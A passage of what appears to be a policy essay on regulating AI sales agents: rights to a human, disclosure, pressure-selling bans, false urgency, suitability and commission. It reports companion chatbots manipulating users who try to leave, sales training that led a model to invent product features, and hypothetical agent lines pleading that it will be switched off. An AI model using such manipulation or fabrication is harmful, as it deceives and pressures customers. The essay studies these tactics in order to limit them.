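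Within that field, the right clearly extends to selling. According to a European Parliament summary, a consumer whose trader uses tools such as chatbots can ask for a person before she signs, to help her understand how the contract would affect her finances. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* adds that she can also ask after signing if there is good reason, and that laws for particular sectors can take precedence over the directive. Where a laptop warranty counts as insurance, the student might therefore be entitled to a person for the $150 warranty but not for the $900 laptop.

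Outside financial services, EU consumers have no general right to deal with a human instead of a chatbot, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Traders must still provide a postal address, a telephone number and an email address, so a chatbot can't be the only way to contact them, though an email address won't help much during a sales conversation.

California's AB 1609 covers far more products. From January 2027, large businesses must make a good-faith effort during business hours to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes of the customer's request (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026). A business can also comply by offering an appointment within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

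Assemblymember Zbur presented the bill as a remedy for bad customer support. *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), from his office, describes people who spend hours in automated systems without getting their problem resolved. But the bill's text is broader. It defines customer service to include service to "prospective" customers relating to the sale of goods, which seems to cover a chat agent that recommends laptops.

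The law has at least two gaps. It protects people who live in California, but it determines residence from the address on the customer's account, and a first-time visitor to a shop has no account. It's also unclear whether an agent that phones someone to sell her a warranty is providing "customer service". A court could reasonably decide that it isn't, because she never asked for any.

Whether a right to speak to a person helps a customer depends on why she wants one. A person may be better at answering an unusual question, and may have the authority to make an exception. But a customer who asks for a person because she feels pressured may end up under more pressure, since the person may earn commission and may be harder to refuse. In the Chinese debt-collection study, human callers collected more money than the AI did. The choice to use the right should therefore be the customer's, and a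 trader shouldn't be allowed to transfer her to a human salesperson because she has declined an offer.

### Knowing the machine but not its purpose

The disclosure rules for AI and the older rules for salespeople require different information.

| Rule | Must customers learn that it is a machine? | Must they learn that it is selling? |
|---|---|---|
| US Telemarketing Sales Rule | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes, unless obvious | No |
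| California's bot law | The seller must not mislead them about it | No |
| California's AB 1609 | Yes, if they might take it for a human | No |

Laws other than the AI rules partly cover the disclosure of commercial purpose. In the EU, for example, hiding the commercial purpose of a practice can count as misleading when the context doesn't reveal it. But a trader who follows only the AI rules can leave customers with a mistaken idea of what the machine is for. "I'm an AI shopping assistant" truthfully discloses that the agent is a machine, but it could describe either an agent that looks for the cheapest suitable laptop or one instructed to sell the most profitable. The word "assistant" suggests that it works for the customer.

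A better opening would combine the two duties: "I'm an automated sales agent for this shop, and I recommend only products it sells." If a sponsor pays for some recommendations, the agent should say that too. The evidence from sponsored labels and from the bank's chatbot suggests the agent will keep most of its influence after such a disclosure. The disclosure is still worth requiring because it is very easy to add and makes it harder for the trader to claim later that the agent was only giving neutral advice.

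The telemarketing rule also offers a model for conversations that change purpose. It covers upsells, which are further offers made in the same call after an initial transaction, and requires the seller to disclose whatever differs from what the customer has already heard. The rule does not cover website chats, but they raise the same problem. If the student opens the chat to ask about a delivery and the agent starts offering her a warranty, the agent could be required to tell her that it is now selling. This would work for a separate offer like the warranty, but not for an agent that steers her through its descriptions of the laptops, because there the advice and the selling are in the same sentences.

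## Bans on high-pressure selling

A sales agent that has introduced itself honestly can still rush a customer, wear her down or make her feel guilty. Consumer law bans some of these tactics even when everything the seller says is true. European legislators set the limits on pressure with both a general test and a list of forbidden tactics.

### The European test and the blacklist

Under Article 8 of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a sales practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, and leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. For each of the last two conditions, a likely effect is enough.

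The factors a court must consider under Article 9 include the timing, location, nature and persistence of the practice, any threatening or abusive language, and any obstacles to cancelling or switching. The court must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement.

If the invented electronics shop's agent offers the student a warranty once more after she declines it, it has probably annoyed her but not significantly impaired her freedom. But suppose she mentions that her father has just died and that she can't face anything else going wrong. If the agent repeats her words each time she declines, it is both persisting and exploiting a misfortune, and the shop would have much more trouble defending that.

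The directive blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's decision. Some of the blacklist's entries are poorly suited to chat conversations.

| Blacklisted tactic | Possible version in a laptop chat | Does the wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that an offer lasts only a very limited time | "The warranty costs $150 only until midnight" | Yes, if the price stays the same |
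| Impression that the customer can't leave the premises without a contract | "I can't release your basket until you choose a warranty" | Doubtful, because a chat has no premises |
| Persistent and unwanted solicitation by phone, email or other remote media | Repeated offers after she has declined | Arguably, though she opened the chat |
| Explicit claim that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale | "They'll switch me off if I don't sell a warranty today" | Doubtful, because the agent is not the trader |

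The table does not include a false claim that an item is the "last one in stock" because the blacklist entry covers only false claims about limited time. A false stock claim still counts as misleading information about availability under Article 6, but only if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

### British and American counterparts

Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* also prohibits harassment, coercion and undue influence. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. A shop might hold such a position if it knows how often its laptops break and the customer doesn't.

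The British list of factors omits persistence, although a court can still consider it as part of the nature of the practice. The British text is broader on exploitation. It refers to "any vulnerability of a consumer" and does not require a grave misfortune that the trader knew about. The blacklist in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* is also easier to apply to a chat, because it bans persistent and unwanted solicitations "by any means" other than home visits, which have their own entry.

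American law is more specific about phone calls than about chats. The Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits threats, intimidation and obscene language. It also prohibits repeated calls intended to annoy, abuse or harass, and calls to people who have asked the seller to stop. An AI agent's intent is hard to establish, so an authority would probably have to look for it in the seller's instructions or in complaints the seller ignored.

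For website chats, the main federal rule is the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Falsely telling a customer that an item is the last one in stock is plainly deceptive. Truthful nagging is banned only if it is unfair, which means it must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A seller would argue that the customer could have avoided any injury by closing the chat. FTC staff take a broader view of deceptive design, which they described in 2022 as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy", but their description does not have the status of a rule.

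### Why pressure pays

Sellers have a good reason to hurry customers, because a customer who leaves may find something better. *Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) presents an economic model of this. A buyer learns how much she likes a seller's product, then either buys it at once or looks elsewhere. Looking takes time, and she can't know what she will find. The seller can't stop her from leaving but can make it harder or more expensive to come back.

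Suppose the $900 laptop is worth $1,000 to the student, so buying it would leave her $100 better off. Looking at other shops would take an evening, which she values at $20. She has a one-in-four chance of finding a laptop that would leave her $220 better off, and otherwise she will find nothing she wants.

If she can return and pay the same price, looking around is worth $110 on average (a quarter of $220, plus three-quarters of $100, minus $20). That is more than the $100 from buying now, so she looks. If the offer expires when she leaves, looking is worth only $35, and she buys at once. Charging returning customers $15 more is also enough to make her buy at once, because looking is then worth $98.75, slightly less than the $100 from buying now.

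Armstrong and Zhou call the second tactic a buy-now discount and show that it is profitable under mild assumptions about demand. An offer that actually expires is profitable under narrower assumptions, because the seller loses every customer who would have come back. In their worked example, a buy-now discount raised the share of buyers who never looked elsewhere from 20% to about 70%. The seller's profit rose by 13% and consumers' total benefit fell by 2%. Because consumers' benefit was much larger to begin with, the two changes are about equal in money, so the discount mainly transferred money from customers to the seller. The expiring offer left profit unchanged and consumers about 6% worse off.

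A false deadline is better for the seller than a real one because it scares the customer into buying now, but the seller can still sell to her if she returns. Armstrong and Zhou quote the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who infiltrated a vacuum-cleaner company and found that it trained staff to claim company policy prohibited a second visit.

The model also suggests that sellers as a group might welcome a ban. In the version with linear demand, when two sellers both deter comparison shopping, prices rise, customers get less suitable products, and the sellers usually earn less than if neither did. Each seller still has a reason to start doing it.

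These tactics work only if the seller can recognise a returning customer. Unlike a supermarket, a chat agent connected to customer accounts or browser cookies can do this. It can also make each visitor a casual, one-off offer, as a doorstep salesperson does.

Nobody in the model lies or bullies, so a ban on false deadlines would still allow a genuine "10% off if you order during this chat" offer, which discourages comparison just as a false deadline does. A rule could require an AI agent to keep any price it offers open for a day or two and send the customer a link to it. This would end some real discounts for quick decisions, but software can hold a price at almost no cost.

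### Action against false urgency

Regulators have found false urgency easier to prove than other kinds of pressure. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pursued the mattress retailer Emma Sleep for three and a half years before the High Court approved a settlement on May 22, 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the company admitted that it used countdown timers with "time-limited" discounts that it offered every day for most of 2022, and again from December 2022 to March 2024. The CMA also believed that the timers restarted when they ran out or when the customer refreshed the page, according to Gowling WLG, another law firm.

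Emma also told customers that a mattress was in high demand because people had viewed it 6,458 times in 24 hours. Emma sold seven that day and had normal stock. The view count may well have been accurate, but by citing it Emma wrongly suggested that the mattress might sell out.

Under the settlement, Emma can't use a timer if it runs a substantially similar promotion within 28 days of the timer's end, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. It must also record its compliance and, according to Bristows, give the CMA data on the timers and demand claims it showed from June to November 2026. Directors could go to prison if the company breaches the order. But in July the High Court refused the CMA an enforcement order in the remaining part of the case, which concerned "was/now" prices (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2026).

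Newer cases should move faster. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a trader broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover, as Ashurst's *Mind the nudge* explains. In November 2025, it began investigating whether time-limited sales at Wayfair and Appliances Direct ended when the retailers said they would. Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026) reports that the CMA fined both. The Appliances Direct case also covered optional charges, so its fine is not clear evidence of false urgency. Across all its consumer cases, the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026, according to Cochrane's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026).

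The urgency cases against Emma, Wayfair and Appliances Direct concerned promotions on websites, where an investigator can see the same pages as customers. An AI agent, by contrast, can invent a shortage for one customer and not for the next. The same law applies to both, as the CMA (2026) confirmed in November when Meta's assistant Muse launched in Britain. CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives the example of an agent telling a customer that 78,000 people with her criteria have been shown a product and only three are left. If that were false, an authority would need a record of the conversation to prove it.

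Under Article 12 of the European directive, an authority or court can require a trader to prove a factual claim and can treat the claim as false if the trader fails. A shop could therefore lose a case because it kept no record of how many laptops it had when its agent wrote "last one".

### Turning the bans into checks

Words like "undue" and "persistent" need more exact definitions before a reviewer or the trader's own software can apply them to a transcript. The chat from the invented electronics shop shows how such definitions could work for three tactics.

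Suppose the agent writes, "This is the last one at $900." A reviewer checks the stock record for the time of the message. The claim was false if the shop had forty machines, and true but misleading if it had one and expected thirty more the next morning. The reviewer should therefore also look at stock and prices over the following days. The settlement with Emma takes a similar approach to promotions that return soon after a timer ends. An output filter could prevent most violations by blocking any scarcity claim that doesn't match a catalogue search.

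A ban on persistent selling requires a way to count sales attempts. Suppose an agent offers a student a warranty on her new laptop and she writes, "No thanks." It mentions the battery and offers again, and she writes, "No, really." When she goes to pay, it adds, "Last chance to protect your new laptop," which is a third attempt after two refusals. A rule could count any message that invites her to buy the warranty or reconsider it, but not an answer to her own question about it. The count should include the checkout page and later emails. Otherwise the agent could stop after two attempts and the shop's email software could make the third.

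Guilt is harder to ban because reviewers will disagree about which sentences are manipulative. A rule about what the agent may say once a customer starts to leave would avoid most of that disagreement. After the student writes "I'll think about it, bye", the agent could be allowed to say goodbye, tell her how long her basket will last and give her a link. It could not make a new offer, ask another question or comment on her decision. "After all the time we've spent on this, you're leaving it unprotected?" would break the rule whether or not it made her feel guilty. This rule is stricter than European law, which would prohibit the message only if it significantly affected her freedom of choice, but a reviewer could apply it in seconds.

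### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

The best evidence on pressuring people who try to leave a conversation comes from AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or romance. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellness and produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

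The researchers then tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a farewell. They randomly assigned each person one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
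| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaint that the user hadn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral goodbye, and hinting at something unsaid worked best. In a statistical analysis, the researchers linked the hint's effect to curiosity, and the extra messages to anger as well. They found no role for guilt or enjoyment. They also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of these, the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

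In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the pretended grab and 70 after "I exist solely for you". It was 43 after the hint, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye. Customers' annoyance therefore won't reliably deter companies from using the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

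This is only indirect evidence about selling. Nobody in the experiments bought anything, and someone who stays another minute to complain is not close to buying. Participants were paid for the session, and the chatbot had spent 15 minutes acting as a friend. Shoppers may close the tab without saying goodbye. Even with companion and similar chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell. A direct test would randomly vary how a shop's agent responds when customers decline a warranty, then record who buys one and who later cancels.

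The results suggest that a ban aimed only at guilt would miss the more effective tactic, the hint. A shop's version might be "Before you go, there's one more offer I can show you." This contains no guilt, threat or false statement, but it would break a rule against making new offers after a customer says goodbye.

### What changes with a machine

An AI agent doesn't tire and costs little to run, so its persistence has almost no natural limit. Suppose each further attempt persuades one in a hundred customers who have already refused, and the shop earns $50 on a warranty. Each attempt would be worth 50 cents on average. At the costs and conversation lengths in Tannenbaum's trial, an attempt of two more messages costs about 75 cents with human staff and 1.5 cents with an agent. A shop seeking profit would therefore have human staff stop after a refusal but let an agent continue for as long as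 the customer stays, unless it expected to lose the customer's future business.

Customers may also feel less pressure from each attempt when it comes from a machine, since people seem to find machines easier to refuse. This protection weakens if the agent can find out what worries the customer. A language model can pick out a remark about a strict father or a failed exam from an hour of chat and mention it at the right moment. The experiments on personal data suggest that an agent gains little from having a customer's profile beforehand, but they didn't test the use of a painful detail the customer had just revealed.

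The European test deals poorly with agents that exploit what a customer tells them. It covers the exploitation of a misfortune only if the trader is aware of it, and a shop could argue that no employee read the chat. Authorities should reject that argument and treat whatever the customer tells the agent as known to the trader, because the trader chose to let software act on it. The general test also refers to the average consumer, or to the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group, but the agent writes its message for one person. A remark about a customer's father might affect her strongly and hardly anyone else.

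The ban on pleading for one's job should cover any claim that an AI agent itself will suffer if the customer doesn't buy. An agent has no wages to lose, but it could claim that the shop's owner will delete it, and people have responded to a companion that claimed to need them. Armstrong and Zhou mention a saleswoman who burst into tears and told a customer she'd be in trouble with her boss. An agent could tell the same story in every chat. The ban's existing wording still applies if the agent truthfully explains that the family who owns the shop may lose their business.

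AI sales agents are also easier to restrain than human staff. A manager can tell staff to accept a customer's first no, but staff on commission can earn more by persisting, and nobody can listen to every conversation. Separate software can count how often a customer refuses a warranty, for example, and stop the AI agent from offering it again. The software will misread some replies, such as "I'm not sure I need that", but these errors are easy to correct.

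### How many times may an agent ask?

A fixed limit on attempts would be easy to check. The main objection is that answering a customer's doubts is ordinary selling, and often useful. If the student declines the warranty because she thinks it excludes accidental damage, an agent that says nothing more leaves her with a false belief. A limit could also become a target, and agents that now stop after one attempt could start making the two the rule allows.

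Both problems are smaller if the rule separates objections from refusals. An objection, such as "Isn't that expensive?" or "I never break anything", gives the agent something to answer, so the agent may reply and ask once more. After a plain refusal, such as "No thanks", the agent should stop selling that product unless the customer brings it up again. A customer who never clearly refuses would then face at most two attempts per product in one conversation.

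If the agent stops at the first no, a customer will occasionally miss out on a warranty she would have been glad to have. The shop can make this less likely by stating what the warranty covers in its first offer and leaving a link to the terms. The case for stopping at the first no is even stronger on outbound calls, because the customer did not ask for the conversation, and the agent should then offer to end the call.

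The cost to traders of limiting repeated offers is unknown. Tannenbaum's trial did not compare agents with different limits on repeated offers. Training Javo to respect limits barely lowered its sales score with simulated customers, but none of those limits concerned repeated offers. A trader could measure this cost by randomly assigning customers to agents that stop after one, two or three refusals, and comparing cancellations as well as sales.

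## Suitability rules and sales commission

Suitability rules require a seller to recommend only what fits the customer's needs and circumstances. Bans on pressure limit how a seller may push a product but have little to do with which product the seller recommends. An agent that accepts a customer's first refusal can still recommend the wrong laptop. So far, suitability rules mainly bind people who sell investments and insurance. Many of them earn more when the customer buys, so regulators have had to deal with sellers' pay as well as their advice.

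### The American duties

The basic American rule is FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the body through which the American securities industry regulates its brokers. The rule has three parts:

- Reasonable-basis suitability: the broker must understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific suitability: the product must also fit this customer, given her age, finances, tax status, experience, goals and tolerance for risk.
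- Quantitative suitability: a series of recommendations must not be excessive when taken together, even if each would be sensible alone.

The invented electronics shop's $150 warranty would pass the first test if it benefits some customers. It would probably fail the second for a student whose home insurance already covers her laptop. The third would matter if the agent also recommended a backup plan and an antivirus subscription, each reasonable alone but together too much for a $900 laptop. Brokers cannot disclaim these duties, so under the same rules a disclaimer such as "our assistant can make mistakes" would not excuse an unsuitable recommendation.

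Since June 2020, brokers who advise ordinary households have had to follow a stricter rule instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff guide, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), divides the rule into four obligations. The last column of the table shows what each would look like in the laptop shop, although they don't apply there.

| Obligation | What the broker must do | Equivalent for the shop's agent |
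|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explain fees, conflicts of interest and important limits on what it recommends | Mention that the shop earns more on the warranty than on the laptop |
| Care | Reasonably believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest | Ask about existing insurance before recommending the warranty |
| Conflict of interest | Identify conflicts, then disclose, reduce or remove them | Remove instructions that favour high-margin products |
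| Compliance | Write and enforce policies that make the other duties work | Review transcripts and correct the agent |

The broker must also consider reasonable alternatives among the products it offers, though it doesn't have to recommend the cheapest. Regulators judge the recommendation by what the broker knew at the time, so recommending a bad warranty would still be bad advice if the laptop later broke.

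### Three European tests

European law requires more of a seller who advises than of one who only takes orders. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, a firm that gives personal investment advice must carry out a suitability test, which covers the customer's knowledge, finances and goals. The firm may recommend only what suits the customer.

A firm that sells a complex investment without advising on it applies an appropriateness test, which checks only whether the customer has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks. If she doesn't, the firm must warn her, but it may still sell her the investment.

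The Insurance Distribution Directive adds a demands-and-needs test, under which the seller must use the information the customer gives to establish what she needs, and any policy it proposes must be consistent with those needs. Shops that sell cover for their own goods are largely exempt when the premium is no more than €600 a year, but the insurer must still make sure that the shop considers the customer's demands and needs. Where the student's warranty counts as insurance, it would probably fall under these lighter rules. They suit a shop's chat better than the investment tests do, because the agent would have to find out that she already has cover for drops but would not have to find out what her parents earn.

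### When a sales remark becomes a recommendation

The American duties start only when the seller makes a recommendation. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and judges whether one was made from the facts and circumstances of each case. In its guide, the SEC considers whether a message could reasonably be seen as a "call to action" and would reasonably influence an investor to trade a particular security. The more closely the seller tailors the message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

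In the laptop chat, "Our warranty lasts three years" is information, while "You cycle to lectures every day, so I'd add the warranty" is a recommendation. An AI sales agent tailors almost every reply to what the customer has written, so this test would cover much of what it writes. The test might not cover the same words in a printed advertisement.

Steering customers through product descriptions is harder to classify as a recommendation. The book chatbots influenced readers' choices partly by describing rival titles blandly, which they could do without telling anyone what to buy. FINRA exempts general information only if it doesn't amount to a recommendation, "standing alone or in combination with other communications". A regulator could therefore treat five slanted descriptions as one recommendation, but a seller would answer that each description was true. A rule for AI sellers could avoid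 this dispute by defining a recommendation to include any selection or comparison of products that responds to a customer's stated needs.

### Who holds the licence

American regulators have so far applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have covered a chat agent trained to favour the firm's own funds, but the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. FINRA repeated in its 2026 oversight report that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. It also listed badly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, because they might lead an agent to pursue a target in ways that harm investors. The EU's securities authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions,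 whether people or AI tools make them.

These positions make the firm answerable, and the firm must hold the licence. Regulation Best Interest applies to brokerage firms and the "natural persons" associated with them. Software is not a natural person, and it cannot take the qualification exams that human brokers must pass.

A human broker who follows an order to sell unsuitable funds can be barred from the industry, which gives him a personal reason to refuse. An AI agent has no licence or career to lose, so this safeguard is missing when no licensed individual is involved. Regulators could partly restore it by requiring the firm to name a licensed employee who approves the agent's instructions and can lose that licence over them.

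The vendor's legal position depends partly on how it is paid. A company that rents out an agent for a flat fee is selling software, but one that takes a share of each investment sold starts to resemble a broker, because American authorities treat payment per transaction as a strong sign of brokerage. Traders can avoid much of the problem by not letting the agent make recommendations, as Tannenbaum did when he limited it to booking consultations on financial sites.

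### What auditors heard from financial advisers

Regulated human sellers are a poor standard for AI agents. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to present different investment portfolios to American financial advisers. Some auditors presented a portfolio built by chasing recent high returns, a mistake that benefits advisers who earn fees from frequent changes to the portfolio. Others had much of their money in one company's stock or held a sensible mix of index funds with very low fees, which leave advisers less to earn.

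The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that were profitable for themselves. They encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio. Schoar has explained that honest advisers may struggle to compete if many customers know little about finance, because less scrupulous rivals can attract those customers with exaggerated claims.

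The evidence from India is more detailed. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied life insurance, where they could identify bad advice fairly objectively. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines such cover with savings, but they calculated that a term policy plus a savings account could provide more than six times as much value. Agents nevertheless earned more from selling whole life policies. At one bank, the highest commission was 35% of the first year's premium for whole life and 25% for term, and the whole life premium was much larger.

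Auditors memorised a script, visited each agent for about 35 minutes and asked for a recommendation. When one auditor asked for term insurance, the agent responded, "You want term: Are you planning on killing yourself?" In 60 pilot visits, auditors asked for risk cover and said they preferred to save in a bank. Only 9% of the agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, among customers who needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended it alone and 74% recommended whole life alone.

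The researchers then varied the auditors' stated needs and beliefs. Some auditors said they wanted affordable protection for their families, while others said they wanted to save and lacked the discipline to do it alone. Separately, each auditor mentioned having heard that either term or whole life insurance was a good product. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance when the auditor needed it, and 10 points more likely when the auditor had heard it was good. They usually recommended it in addition to whole life insurance, not in place of it, which made little sense for someone who wanted only protection.

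This matters for AI agents because contradicting a customer can lose the sale. Human agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable product would have paid them more, and a model that learns from successful sales could easily learn to do the same. Tannenbaum's agent usually asked about needs before it recommended anything, but that doesn't show whether the recommendation fitted the answers.

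Neither audit included a comparison group of sellers on a fixed salary, so the results don't show how much of the bad advice was due to commission. In the later version of the Indian study, published under the same title, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) surveyed agents and attributed the poor advice to both commission and limited product knowledge. The official study guide for Indian agents included the claim that no other product could replicate whole life insurance.

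### Did stricter duties improve what customers bought?

In July 2010, India began requiring agents to disclose their commission on one product, a life insurance policy that invests the savings in shares. Anagol and colleagues sent auditors to ask agents about the policy before and after the change. Agents recommended it in 80% to 90% of visits before the change and in 40% to 65% immediately after. After adjusting for differences between the agents visited before and after, the researchers estimated a fall of 19 percentage points.

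Customers gained little from this. The agents switched to ordinary whole life policies, whose commissions were also high but did not have to be disclosed, and recommended term insurance no more often than before. A rule for AI sellers that covered only sponsored products could have the same result if a shop's agent switched to recommending unsponsored products with a high margin.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* gives more encouraging evidence. Courts in some American states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, which requires them to act in the client's interest. The study compares deferred annuities, a kind of retirement investment, sold in states with and without this duty. Where the duty applied, customers' returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher after allowing for risk, or about $250 a year on $100,000. This suggests that a duty to the customer can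 modestly improve what sellers recommend.

Talking to another seller may also protect customers. In India, some customers needed term insurance but believed in whole life. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to offer them term insurance when the belief came from a rival agent rather than a friend. The agents may have wanted to show that they knew better than the rival. This protection costs a regulator nothing, and shoppers can try it with a chat agent by mentioning that they are comparing sellers, though nobody seems to have tested whether it works there.

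### Training as a kind of commission

A commission rewards a salesperson for each sale, and training can reward a model for the same thing. Javo, for instance, learned to prefer messages that came before a booking, a sales lead or a stated intention to buy. This resembles a commission paid as soon as the customer agrees to buy, before anyone knows whether she will regret it.

The closest test of such a reward is the experiment by El and Zou, in which models learned from the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. One training method used only the winning pitch from each pair and the reasoning behind it. The other also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

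Before training, the model didn't mention what one product, a case for a Garmin sports watch, was made of. After the simpler training, it praised "high-quality materials". After training with the customers' thoughts, it described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The model had instructions to stay truthful, and the training did not directly reward lying. It rewarded whatever customers preferred, and they couldn't check the material.

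Deceptive pitches remained rare. El and Zou also trained models to win votes and to attract attention on social media, with mixed results. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Rewarding success therefore doesn't always make a model less honest, but a trader can't assume that the model will stay as honest as it was, and should test its accuracy again after every round of sales training.

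The experiment measured misrepresentation but didn't test suitability, because each pair of pitches was for the same product and the models never had to choose between a product that suited the customer and one that paid better. Researchers could test suitability directly by rewarding an agent for selling laptops and warranties to simulated customers with known needs, then counting how often it recommended a warranty to someone who was already covered.

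### What a ban on sales contests would mean for a model

Regulation Best Interest allows commission but requires firms to eliminate contests, quotas and bonuses that depend on selling particular securities, or types of security, within a limited period. According to the SEC guide, the time limit pressures staff to act against customers' interests. Firms may still reward total sales or customer satisfaction.

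If lawmakers copied this ban word for word, a shop could not train its agent to maximise warranty sales in December. The ban would probably allow the training that Javo received, which rewarded progress towards any sale. It would also allow a permanent target for warranties, because it covers only targets with a time limit. That limit makes little sense for software, since a model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains or replaces it, while staff can go back to normal when a contest ends. A version for AI should therefore drop the time limit and ban any training reward that depends on which product the customer buys.

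The SEC's milder suggestions also apply fairly well to AI sales agents. One is to cap the credit that staff can earn across comparable products. A trader could give its model the same score for selling any laptop, so that training would not favour a $900 laptop over a $600 one. The score would still favour selling a warranty over selling none. To weaken that incentive, the trader could count a sale only if the customer keeps the product for 60 days, and give equal credit when the agent correctly advises someone not to buy.

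Inspectors might find these rules easier to enforce than limits on human pay, because a training reward has to exist as code or as labels on data, while a sales manager can hint at a target in conversation without leaving a record. The trader would have to keep the code and labels, and a vendor that trained the model elsewhere would have to provide them.

### Where the comparison with commission fails

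One defence of paying people commission doesn't apply to software. Anagol and colleagues cite economic theory in which commission gives advisers a reason to learn what suits different customers. It also gets them to seek out customers who would not otherwise buy insurance. A model will read the whole catalogue and answer at any hour whatever its training rewarded, so a trader loses less by removing the sales reward from its training than by ending commission for people.

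Ignorance is also easier to fix in an AI agent than in a person. The Indian agents needed better training as well as better incentives, but a shop can give its AI agent every policy document and repair record it has. If the agent then recommends a warranty to someone who is already covered, the shop can hardly blame a lack of product knowledge.

Removing the reward for sales from a model's training has less effect than ending a salesperson's commission. A salesperson who moves from commission to a salary has a new incentive immediately. A model receives nothing when it sells, and it continues to behave as it was trained to after the reward is removed. Regulators would need to examine how the model sells now as well as how the trader trained it.

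The comparison also leaves out the simplest way to make an agent biased, which is to instruct it in the system prompt. The researchers got the book chatbots to sell sponsored titles this way, without training them to do so. A ban on certain training targets would therefore achieve little unless it also covered system prompts and the order in which a catalogue tool returns products.

### Should a laptop have to suit the customer?

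Suitability rules have stayed mostly within finance partly because finding out what a customer needs takes a professional's time. That reason applies much less to a chat agent, which can ask two questions for a fraction of a cent. The warranty example shows what the answers would be worth. It assumes that a covered repair costs $400, nobody needs more than one in three years, and the shop's records support the risks below, which are invented.

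| Customer | Chance of a covered repair | Average benefit | Compared with the $150 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the laptop on a desk | 12% | $48 | $102 less |
| Cycles with it every day | 40% | $160 | $10 more |
| Cycles with it, but home insurance covers drops | 12% | $48 | $102 less |

The cyclist's laptop has a 12% chance of failing by itself, and she has a 28% chance of dropping it. Her home insurance covers drops, so the warranty's average benefit to her is the same as for someone who works at a desk. An agent that asks only how she carries the laptop would recommend the warranty, but one that also asks about insurance would advise her not to buy it.

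A student with no savings might still reasonably pay $102 more than the warranty's average value, because a sudden $400 bill could leave her without a computer during exams. The agent can't know how much avoiding that risk is worth to her. It could tell her she has a 12% chance of a $400 bill and let her decide, which would be far more than most warranty buyers learn.

Differences in taste make suitability harder to judge for the laptop itself. Two investors can compare what they paid and what they got back, and the Indian whole life policy was worse by that measure for anyone who only wanted cover. No similar measure shows that a $900 laptop is wrong for someone who writes essays. She may like the screen, or want a machine that feels good to use. A suitability rule would hardly work at all for novels. An agent that refused to recommend a difficult book because the reader seemed to prefer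 easy ones would be annoying and presumptuous.

A full duty would also make shops collect more data. FINRA requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to learn a customer's finances, age and tax status unless they can document why a factor is irrelevant. Under Regulation Best Interest, brokers must keep the information for at least six years after the customer closes her account or they update it. It would be absurd to require this for a laptop sale. It would also be risky, because an agent that must ask what a customer can afford also gets information about how much it might persuade her to spend.

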